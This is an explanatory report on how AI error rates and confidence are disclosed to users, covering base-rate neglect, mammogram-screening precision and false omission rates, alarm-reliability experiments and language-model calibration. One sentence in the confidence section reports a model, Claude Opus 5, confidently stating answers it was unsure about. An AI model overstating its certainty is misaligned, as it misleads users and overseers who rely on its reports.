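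Of the first 98 people, 39% chose the correct answer of about 2%, and 32% chose 95%. Their success rate was twice that of the Harvard doctors, although they had some chance of guessing the answer from seven multiple-choice options. More than half of those who were right explained their answer with Bayes' rule, so the course or earlier training probably helped.

A second group of 153 answered both the lion question and a version about diseased tomato plants, in which the algorithm wrongly flagged "5 out of 100" healthy bushes and the disease affected 1 in 1,000. Half answered the lion question correctly, and 58% the tomato question. The improvement is much smaller than at Stanford, perhaps partly because one rate was per 100 healthy bushes and the other per 1,000 bushes overall, so readers still had to rescale. Even specialists can mix up the terms. Mike and Hazzan call the 2% the algorithm's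 "true positive rate", which normally means sensitivity and would be 100% here.

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) used COMPAS data from Broward County to try to improve the two-by-two table, which machine-learning researchers call a confusion matrix. In a preliminary survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and one respondent wondered whether a true positive meant "positive positive".

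The researchers then gave each of 483 people one of five displays and asked 11 questions about it. People who saw the standard table answered 6.7 correctly on average. Replacing the jargon with plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended" raised the average to 8.2. A flow chart that used the same labels, with arrows leading from the prediction to the outcome, raised it to 8.9. Tree diagrams and bar charts gave no reliable overall gain over the plainly labelled table.

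Plain labels helped mostly with finding the right cell. They made no reliable difference to scores on a set of four questions, two of which asked in plain words for the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. The flow chart improved scores on that set by only 0.3 of a question. Choosing the right denominator seems to be harder than understanding the words, which is one reason for a developer to print the percentage readers want instead of a table they could derive it from.

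People were also poor judges of which display helped them. They found the plainly labelled table much easier than the standard one, rating it 5.1 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale. They did not find the flow chart any easier than the labelled table, even though they got more answers right with it. A company that chose between the flow chart and the labelled table by asking users which they liked could well pick the less effective one. Shen and colleagues measured understanding, not decisions, so we can't tell from their results whether the people who read the flow chart would have treated a defendant differently.

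### Advice that exaggerates a rare disease

A system's advice can also affect a person's sense of the base rate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose 120 fictitious patients each. The choices were a cold, influenza and dengue fever, and the patients' symptoms were common to all three. The instructions said that colds are the most common human disease, influenza is common, and dengue is very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. For each patient, participants chose a disease, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer.

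Everyone worked with two models, diagnosing 60 patients with each. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue, so the second diagnosed dengue far too often. They selected the cases so that each model was right about 30 patients and wrong about 30. The models therefore looked equally accurate and differed only in the kind of mistake they made.

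Seeing the advice lowered the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth with the balanced model, and raised them by more than half with the dengue-heavy model. The effect of advice on the odds was thus twice as large with the dengue-heavy model, as von Felten and colleagues report. As the session went on, participants using that model also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, while those using the balanced model chose it less often.

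Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as an AI bias and a human bias reinforcing each other. The evidence for the human bias is thin. Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, and the researchers conclude that there was little initial neglect of the rare disease. Participants did fail to distinguish influenza from colds, choosing them about equally often. The dengue figure is also hard to interpret. It is far too high for a disease with six local cases in Europe, but the researchers had generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was not rare in the pool the experiment drew on. Someone who followed the stated base rates faithfully would have missed many true cases.

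A simpler explanation is that people who repeatedly see "dengue" begin to expect dengue. Von Felten and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring, in which a figure or suggestion influences later judgments, could explain part of the result. Whatever the mechanism, people who read a sentence about base rates at the start were still swayed by an hour or so of skewed advice.

The researchers varied the models' mistakes and told participants nothing about error rates, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing precision or any other statistic would have helped. Disclosing accuracy would not have distinguished the models, since both were right on half the cases participants saw. The precision of a dengue diagnosis might have distinguished them, if the researchers had calculated it for a population where dengue is as rare as they said.

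### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that when people follow an AI's wrong advice, they are often neglecting the base rate. On their account, the AI's suggestion is evidence, like a test result, and a rational user would combine it with what they knew beforehand. A user who over-relies on the AI skips that step and takes the system's sensitivity as the probability that its suggestion is right. They compare this to a recruiter who, impressed by a CV, forgets to ask how many managers in the field last three years in the job.

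The proposal fits the 27 Harvard doctors who answered 95%. If an AI had produced the positive result, they would have trusted it far too much. But base-rate neglect can also make people trust an AI too little. Suppose a radiologist using Mirai unconsciously assumes that half of all mammograms show cancer. They will believe that 75% of its flags are right and 26% of its all-clears are wrong, when both true figures are far lower. They would therefore trust flags much too readily and all-clears much too little, whereas someone who simply defers to computers would accept both.

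An experiment could therefore tell the two apart by measuring how often people follow flags and all-clears at several base rates. If over-reliance is base-rate neglect, people should rely too much on flags and too little on all-clears when a condition is rare, and their over-reliance on flags should shrink as the base rate approaches 50%.

The dengue experiment is rough evidence against the proposal. When participants had started with the right disease and the AI suggested a wrong one, they switched to the wrong one 42% of the time with the balanced model and 25% of the time with the dengue-heavy model, so over-reliance was lower with the model that kept recommending the rare disease. The larger problem with that model was under-reliance. When participants were wrong and its advice was right, they accepted the advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They may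 have noticed that it recommended dengue too often and discounted its advice, which would require some attention to base rates.

More recently, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions and found that the biased reasoning could vary from case to case rather than being a steady tendency of certain people. They also point out that a more accurate AI could make over-reliance worse. Users who mistake the system's reliability for the probability that it is right will become more willing to follow it as its reliability improves, and less willing to look at anything else. But the system would also give bad advice less often, so the number of mistakes could still fall.

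Accepting an AI's figure without adjusting it for the base rate is sometimes correct. If a hospital has measured a system's precision on its own patients, that number already includes the base rate, and a doctor who lowered it because the disease is rare would count the rarity twice. The same is true of a well-calibrated probability for a single patient. The proposal is most plausible for systems that show only a flag or are advertised by their sensitivity. It would help little where no sensible base rate exists, as with many questions people put to a chatbot.

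To reduce base-rate neglect, Mikhaylova and colleagues have designed an interface in which the user first enters a hypothesis and how probable they think it is. The system then shows its suggestion and its error rates, and calculates the combined probability. The user can move a slider to see how much the result depends on their starting estimate. In their 2025 paper, they describe the interface as a prototype that still needs testing.

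The weak point of such an interface is likely to be the starting estimate. According to the limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*, clinicians in eight US states estimated the chance of breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors. Their median answer was 5%, but the true figure is 0.2 to 0.3%. If they entered 5% for a test with the error rates in Eddy's problem, the interface would show a 30% chance of cancer after a positive result. With the true base rate, it would show 2%.

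## Precision and false omission rate as disclosures to users

One proposal is for an AI system to display its precision beside every flag and its false omission rate beside every all-clear. A radiologist who opens a mammogram that Mirai has flagged, at a threshold of 0.20, would read that 641 of 29,009 flagged exams had cancer, or 2.2%. A woman with an all-clear would read that 223 of 85,220 cleared exams did, or 0.26%. Both figures already include the base rate, so neither reader has to apply Bayes' rule, and the counts keep the advantage of natural frequencies. Lawyers could give the same two rates to jurors, but the rates are mainly useful for deciding what to do next.

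Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, work out when it makes sense to act on a flag. The condition comes from comparing the expected result of acting with the expected result of ignoring the flag, and it simplifies to:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) > cost of acting on a false alarm ÷ cost of ignoring a true one

Sensitivity matters here only because it affects precision. Suppose a hospital thinks that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as reading an exam needlessly. The odds that a flagged exam has cancer are 1:44, which is higher than 1:100, so a radiologist should read it. For a cleared exam the odds are 1:381, so the radiologist can skip it. If the hospital thought a miss was 500 times as bad, a radiologist should read the cleared exams too, and the system would save no work.

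*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that military sensors that test well can still raise alarms in the field that are often false. The paper suggests arranging such detectors in tiers, which can help because the base rate of real threats is higher when a second detector examines only what the first one flags.

### Measuring the two rates in use

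Precision and the false omission rate both vary with the base rate and the threshold, so the display should also state the base rate and threshold. For example, lowering Mirai's threshold to 0.05 would reduce its precision to 1.1% and its false omission rate to 0.12%. The hospital also needs results from its own cases, and new results whenever its patients, scanners or software change.

Precision is easier to measure than the false omission rate because radiologists follow up flagged exams anyway, whereas all-clears save time because nobody checks them. Bernstein and colleagues could calculate Mirai's false omission rate because radiologists had originally read all 114,229 exams, and the study included only exams with at least twelve months of follow-up in the same health system. The rate may be different among women without complete follow-up, who were excluded.

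Checking a few hundred cleared exams is not enough to measure a low false omission rate precisely. Suppose radiologists read 300 cleared exams and find no cancer. If the true false omission rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the hospital can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives nearly the same limit. Because only 0.76% of the unsorted mammograms had cancer, finding none in 300 cleared exams would not show that the system was better than choosing at random which exams to skip. About one in ten random samples of 300 would contain no cancer.

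The hospital would need about 1,150 checked all-clears without a single miss to lower the limit to 0.26%. A system with Mirai's actual rate would average three misses in that many. Mirai's 223 misses among 85,220 all-clears place its rate between about 0.23% and 0.30%, but few hospitals have that many cases with known outcomes. After 300 checks without a miss, a display could fairly read "No misses in 300 checked, so probably below 1%", whereas "0% of all-clears wrong" would be badly misleading.

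The false omission rate becomes harder to measure once the hospital relies on the system and radiologists stop reading the exams it clears. Radiologists had recalled 141 of the 223 women whose cancers Mirai would have cleared, and the other 82 cancers were found later in the year. If no radiologist had read the cleared exams, some of those 141 cancers would have gone unnoticed until the next screening, after the twelve-month count had closed. In the extreme case where none were found in time, the hospital would have recorded 82 misses and a false omission rate of 0.10%, less than half the original rate, even though the system had not improved.

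A random audit would help. If radiologists read a random tenth of the cleared exams, they would expect to find about 14 of the 141 cancers. From 14 cases, the hospital could estimate that radiologists would catch cancer in between 0.09% and 0.28% of cleared exams. That range is wide, and the audit would use up a tenth of the time saved, but the policy would not shrink the estimate.

### Gross, net and adjusted false omission rates

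A cancer among the cleared exams is not always one that the AI policy caused someone to miss. Bernstein and colleagues therefore define three versions of the false omission rate. All three divide by the number of cleared exams and differ only in which cancers they count.

The gross rate is the ordinary false omission rate, which counts every cancer among the cleared exams. The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists also missed when they read every exam, since the policy would not have changed the outcome for those women. The adjusted net rate also subtracts an allowance for extra cancers that radiologists might find in the flagged exams. They might find more because they would have fewer exams to read, a larger share of those exams would contain cancer, and they would know that the AI had flagged each one.

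The researchers compare two thresholds. The higher, 0.20, maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a criterion known as Youden's J. They chose the lower, 0.05, so that the policy would not increase missed cancers overall if radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the flagged exams.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
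| Gross: all cancers among cleared exams | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
| Net: those that radiologists had caught | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
| Adjusted net, assuming a 30% gain | 121 (0.14%) | None (0.00%) |
| Flagged cancers that radiologists had missed | 66 | 129 |
| Cleared women without cancer whom radiologists had recalled | 5,803 | 2,444 |

At 0.20, 30% of the 66 previously missed cancers is about 20, and subtracting 20 from 141 leaves 121. At 0.05, 30% of 129 is about 39, which is more than the 30 cancers the policy would miss, so the result is slightly below zero and the researchers report it as none.

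Bernstein and colleagues assumed the 30% for illustration. They say that the true figure is unknown, and also calculate results for 10%, 50% and 70%. At the lower threshold, radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they used to miss to keep total misses from rising. If they found only 10%, the policy would cause about 17 additional misses. At the higher threshold, the policy would cause 75 more misses than before even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they used to miss.

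The assumption is also weakest at the 0.05 threshold, where it matters most. If radiologists improve because they read fewer exams and a larger share of those exams have cancer, they should improve less at 0.05 than at 0.20. At 0.05, the AI removes only 36% of exams, and 1.1% of the remaining exams have cancer. At 0.20, it removes 75%, and 2.2% of the remaining exams have cancer. The researchers acknowledge that the gain probably varies with the threshold and propose measuring it by having radiologists read the same exams with and without the AI's sorting.

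The last row of the table shows a benefit that none of the three rates includes. At 0.20, the policy would spare 5,803 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, 63% of all such recalls in the data. Radiologists might offset some of this benefit by recalling more healthy women from the flagged group if they came to expect cancer there. Youden's J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, regardless of how much harm a missed cancer or a needless recall does.

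A hospital deciding whether to adopt the policy needs the net rate, and the adjusted rate once someone has measured the gain, but a woman who gets an all-clear needs the gross rate, because it includes cancers that a radiologist would also have missed. At the lower threshold, a vendor could advertise a false omission rate of 0.00%, with a footnote about the adjustment, even though 49 of the 41,127 women cleared had cancer.

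### Precision against sensitivity for the same system

Very few experiments have compared how people respond to the precision and the sensitivity of the same system. Two laboratory studies come closest, but both used students and simple simulated detectors, so they offer only indirect evidence about doctors or patients using current AI.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested 60 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while watching for people in photographs from drones. A detector announced "Danger" when it found someone. Participants could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant neglecting the joystick. One group knew the detector's predictive values (its precision and the share of its all-clears that were right), another knew its sensitivity and specificity, and a third knew its overall accuracy. To make sure they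 understood the definitions, participants first had to calculate their group's figures correctly from an example. Everyone used a weaker and a stronger detector for 50 trials each.

| | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54% | 78% |
| Share of all-clears that were right | 92% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 93% |
| Specificity | 69% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
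| All-clears accepted without checking: | | |
| by the group shown predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| by the group shown overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| by the group shown sensitivity and specificity | 38% | 60% |

The type of statistic participants knew made a large difference to whether they accepted an all-clear. With the weaker detector, participants who knew that 92% of all-clears were right accepted more than twice as many as those who knew the detector's sensitivity and specificity. The second group kept leaving the joystick to look at empty photographs, which lowered their total scores.

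Du and colleagues treat 92% and 97% as the ideal acceptance rates, because a perfect user would check only the 8 or 3 all-clears in every 100 that were wrong. But users can't know which ones are wrong. If all the all-clears look alike, the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on how much time checking takes. Checking took time from a ten-second trial, and never checking would have lost at most 0.4 points per all-clear on average, so accepting all of them was probably best. The group with predictive values came closest to accepting all of them, too.

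Showing predictive values had no reliable effect on what participants did after an alert, how accurately they found people, or how much they trusted the detector. Participants checked most alerts from the weaker detector whatever they knew about it, and some said the joystick task was boring. The experiment therefore gives more support for showing a figure after an all-clear than for showing precision after a flag. Total scores were nearly as high with overall accuracy as with predictive values, perhaps because threats appeared in 30% of trials. Accuracy would be a much poorer guide in a screening programme, where the base rate is under 1%. Participants saw "92% right" instead of "8% wrong", and people may react differently to the second wording.

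The group shown sensitivity and specificity had a further handicap, because participants weren't told the base rate and could only estimate it from experience. Botzer and colleagues removed this handicap in an experiment with 72 engineering students, who inspected simulated factory products with the help of a red or green light. Everyone knew the penalty for each mistake and the base rate of faults, which was either 15% or 85%. The students could adjust the light's threshold every ten products. As they tried out settings, one group saw the predictive values each setting would produce, another saw sensitivity and the false positive rate, and a third saw neither.

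The best threshold is much higher when faults are rare than when they are common. Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold by nearly the right amount, while the other two groups moved it far too little. So telling students the base rate was not enough to make sensitivity as useful as precision. Students lost an average of 8.7 points per product with predictive values, 9.9 with sensitivity and the false positive rate, and 11.8 with neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically reliable.

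None of the groups responded enough to the costs. Sometimes a missed fault cost 120 points and a wrongly discarded product 50, and sometimes the reverse. Students who were given predictive values set thresholds as if they were trying to make as many correct decisions as possible. To decide whether to act on a flag, people have to weigh its precision against the costs of mistakes, and these students mostly left the costs out. A hospital may therefore have to state how many false alarms per cancer found it considers acceptable, as well as the precision.

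Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found a related weakness when they asked people how much they would pay for warnings of a possible loss. Participants knew the base rate and both error rates. When the loss was unlikely, they did not reduce their offers enough for a high false positive rate, and when it was likely, they did not reduce them enough for a high miss rate. This is consistent with people treating the two kinds of error as interchangeable, although false positives cause most of the harm when the event is rare. Predictive values already account for the base rate, so participants would not have had to weight the errors themselves.

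### How people respond to an alarm of known precision

Knowing an alarm's precision does not guarantee a sensible response to it. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were genuine, which is called probability matching. About 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

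Answering alarms at a rate that matches their precision wastes information. If 75% of alarms are genuine, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a genuine one, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers 75% of them, without knowing which are genuine, is right 62.5% of the time.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of precision. In the first of its four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had marked as faulty. The alarm always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. Changing only the base rate of faults moved precision from 10% to 90%. Students practised on 100 containers and then saw a table of the alarm's true counts.

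By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. Individual strategies differed when precision was 50% or lower: 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The students who answered some tended to respond more often than they would have by matching their response rate to the precision. At a precision of 50%, for example, they answered 66% of alarms.

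Ignoring the alarms was a good strategy when precision was below 50%, because students had the same number of points at stake whichever mistake they made. It would be a bad strategy in breast screening, where a flag with a precision of 2.2% is still worth a radiologist's attention. Reporting only the 2.2% could therefore do harm if radiologists responded as the students did to an alarm with 10% precision. Botzer and colleagues cite a later study by Bliss in which people who knew the precision of a good but imperfect alarm were less likely to answer every alarm than people who did not know it. When misses are very harmful, a display should probably include advice on what to do as well as how often the flag is right.

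Users may ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could compare the alarm with other data before responding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This remained true when checking took more effort, although the extra effort did affect how they responded. Radiologists can look at the image, so they are in a better position than someone who receives only an alert.

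People were slower to stop trusting all-clears. When at least 80% of green lights were right, students accepted nearly all of them. At the highest base rate, only 41% were right, so the best response was to treat a green light as an alarm. All but two students in that group still accepted at least some green lights, although they had seen the true counts. Disclosing a high false omission rate may therefore not be enough to make people override an all-clear.

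### Disclosing a system's overall quality

A system that answers every question has only one error rate of this kind. Its accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, so it gives users the same sort of information as precision. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when people learn this figure. In the study, 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. After making five guesses, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers had selected the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were right. Only half of the participants knew the AI's accuracy.

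| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched answers about equally often whether it was 20% or 60% accurate. Those with the 20% adviser ended up about five percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own. When they knew its accuracy, they switched less and the loss disappeared. People with the 60% adviser gained about ten points whether or not they knew its accuracy. Participants had expected an AI to get about three of the five right, so disclosure changed their behaviour only when the adviser was worse than that.

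The evidence that people benefited from knowing the worst adviser's accuracy is weaker than it first appears. The two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. The group that knew the AI's accuracy avoided a loss only relative to its own first guesses, which happened to be worse than the other group's. The 40% adviser allows a more direct comparison, since people who knew its accuracy finished six percentage points ahead of those who did not.

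The experiment also prevented participants from making the best use of a very poor adviser, because they could only keep their own guess or adopt the AI's. An AI that is right 20% of the time when there are three options is worse than chance. Someone who ruled out its choice and picked at random from the other two would be right 40% of the time. Participants also had an unusually relevant figure, since it described the AI's performance on the transcripts in front of them. Users outside a laboratory have to rely on results from earlier cases.

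Accuracy figures can also help people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones were usually wrong. Some participants saw an accuracy label, while others saw no information about the systems. The label was imperfect because a third of the bad systems had done well on a test but were unreliable in use.

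| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among systems with a good label | Delegations to lemons, no label | Delegations to lemons, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The labels did not change how often people delegated, but they made people much better at choosing a system when lemons were not too common. In the markets with three and six lemons, participants with labels made about one more correct decision in ten. With nine lemons, the labels did not reliably increase earnings.

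The rising base rate of lemons is enough to explain most of the decline. A good label is like an all-clear from a test, and its false omission rate rises as lemons become more common. Someone who chose at random among the well-labelled systems would pick a lemon 33% of the time in the middle market and 75% of the time in the worst one, not far from what participants did. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may find the labels harder to use as lemons become more common, but this could account for only a small part of the decline. A regulator who required accuracy labels would get much less benefit from them in a market full of poor systems than in one where most systems were good.

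Thirty further participants, all in the market with nine lemons, also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which identified the one good system with certainty. This disclosure helped them find the good system, and only 7.7% of their delegations went to a lemon. But they still made 42% of the decisions themselves, although they were unlikely to match the good system's 90% accuracy. As a result, they made about five fewer correct decisions out of 30.

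A published figure may also influence users less than the performance they observe. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were correct, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. The experiment tested stated confidence, not a published error rate, but a similar effect would be unsurprising. A radiologist who has just seen ten false alarms in a row may give little weight to the displayed precision, even though such a run is ordinary when precision is 2.2%.

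Users learn error rates poorly from experience when the cases vary or the correct answers are hidden. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues usually estimated their alarm's errors well after 100 trials with feedback. But in the market experiment, where the systems changed every round, participants' estimates of how many were lemons hardly improved over 30 decisions. Hospital radiologists learn much more about the accuracy of flags than of all-clears, so displaying the false omission rate may add more to what they know than displaying precision, even though the false omission rate is harder to measure.

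### Warnings without a number

Most chatbots carry a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" and no error rate. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings would help people who ask chatbots about their health, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the short disclaimer. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some also explained how chatbots generate text. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about their trust in chatbots for health information.

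The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. The explanations of how chatbots work had no reliable additional effect. People who read the cards also became less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but their preference for chatbots as emotional companions did not change.

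The cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence in that decision was 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is plausible because a general warning applies equally to correct and wrong answers. It gives people a reason to trust the system less, but they still can't tell whether one answer in three or one in three hundred is wrong.

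Greater confidence might not have been an improvement. Among people who saw only the short disclaimer, those who understood chatbots least were the most confident about when to rely on them. Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence with a single question and did not test whether anyone made better decisions. None of their warnings included an error rate, so the experiment can't show that a number would have worked better. A useful number would also be hard to produce, since a chatbot's accuracy may differ greatly between questions about diabetes and questions about drug doses, and a figure for all health questions would hide the difference.

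## Per-case confidence and calibration curves

Per-case confidence is a separate figure for each answer, rather than one error rate for all health questions. Developers can produce this figure in several ways, none of which directly measures how likely the answer is to be right.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

An image classifier such as Mirai gives each scan a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer trains it so that cases with the condition tend to score higher than cases without it, so the score reflects how much a scan resembles the training cases that had the condition. Whether the score also works as a probability depends partly on how common the condition was in the training cases. Suppose half of the training exams showed cancer, and a score of 0.20 in that set meant a 20% chance of cancer, or odds of 1:4. In the screening set from the mammogram study, the odds of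 cancer before anyone looks at a scan are 1:131 instead of 1:1, so the same score would mean odds of about 1:524, or a 0.2% chance.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", a developer can use the probability of "B" as the confidence. But this number measures how likely the text is to come next, so a common misconception can receive a high probability. *Certainty robustness* (2026) warns that token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible according to the training data. With free-form answers, the number can also be too low, because the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same correct answer.

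In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried to avoid the wording problem by asking a model whether its own answer was true and reading off the probability of the token "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this method with the average probability of the answer's tokens, using school science questions. For one small model, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13 percentage points to 8 or less. For another, it fell only from 38 to between 32 and 34. Both methods require access to token probabilities, which companies often don't give to users of their best models.

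Anyone can estimate a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question several times and counting how often the most common answer appears. This measures how stable the answer is, so it can reveal a guess, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Asking repeatedly also takes more computation, and with four answers the most common answer's share can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

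The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people sound when they are sure, which is different from learning how often they are right. Words like "probably" also have no fixed value, so someone must assign them numbers before checking them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

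A developer can get more detail from a stated number by looking at the alternatives the model nearly wrote. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the model's reply with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 6, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 83%. (Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95.)

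Researchers disagree about which method is best. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work in which stated confidence could beat token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions, while *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites later work that favours token probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and the "True" method at 0.19, but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions the model should skip. With 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

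A model's stated confidence can also differ from what its internal state indicates. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted better-calibrated probabilities from the internal activations of open models than the same models stated in their forecasts. Anthropic reported finding a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Training may contribute to this. *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

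### Building a calibration curve

Confidence from any source is checked by comparing it with results. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients one of four risks of having a disease, and doctors later find out who had it.

| Stated risk | Patients | Had the disease | Observed share | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | −10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | −5 points |
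| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +15 points |

The calibration curve plots the stated risk along the bottom and the observed share up the side. Here it joins the points (10, 20), (30, 35), (70, 60) and (90, 75). If the system were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The two points on the left are above the diagonal, so the system underestimated those patients' risk, and the two on the right are below it, so the system overestimated theirs. The system is overconfident in both cases, because its stated risks are too close to 0 or 100.

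Most systems give many different risk values, so an analyst has to group cases into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the average stated risk in each range against the share of patients who had the disease. For a system that answers questions, the curve shows the share of answers that were right instead.

With so few patients, some of the gaps may be due to chance. If the 30% figure were right, we would expect 6 patients out of 20, so 7 is an ordinary result. The gap at 90% is probably real, because 15 or fewer out of 20 would happen only about 4% of the time if that figure were right.

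### Expected calibration error and the choice of groups

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average stated risk − observed share|

For the 100 patients, this is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 10 percentage points.

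The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the cases. Combining the two middle groups gives 40 patients with an average stated risk of 50%, of whom 19, or 47.5%, had the disease. The errors in the two groups mostly cancel, and the ECE falls to 8 points. If all 100 patients are in one group, the average stated risk is 42% and 42 had the disease, so the ECE is zero.

Very small groups inflate the ECE. If each patient is a separate group, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, and the ECE rises to 34 points. By that method, even a perfect forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have an ECE of 50 points. Chance also raises the ECE when groups are of moderate size. A perfectly calibrated system that gave these four risks to the same numbers of patients would have an average ECE of about 6 points. A developer who reports an ECE should therefore also report how the cases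 were grouped and how many there were.

The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping cases, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the patient had the disease (or the answer was right) and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score for the 100 patients is 0.206. A system that is always 100% confident has a Brier score equal to its error rate, because each right answer adds 0 to the total before averaging and each wrong one adds 1.

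### Recalibration

If a system's stated risks are wrong in a consistent way, a developer can correct them without retraining the system. The simplest method is to replace each stated risk with the observed share, so that 10% becomes 20% and 90% becomes 75%. The ECE on these 100 patients is then zero because the correction was fitted to them, so the developer needs to test it on new patients.

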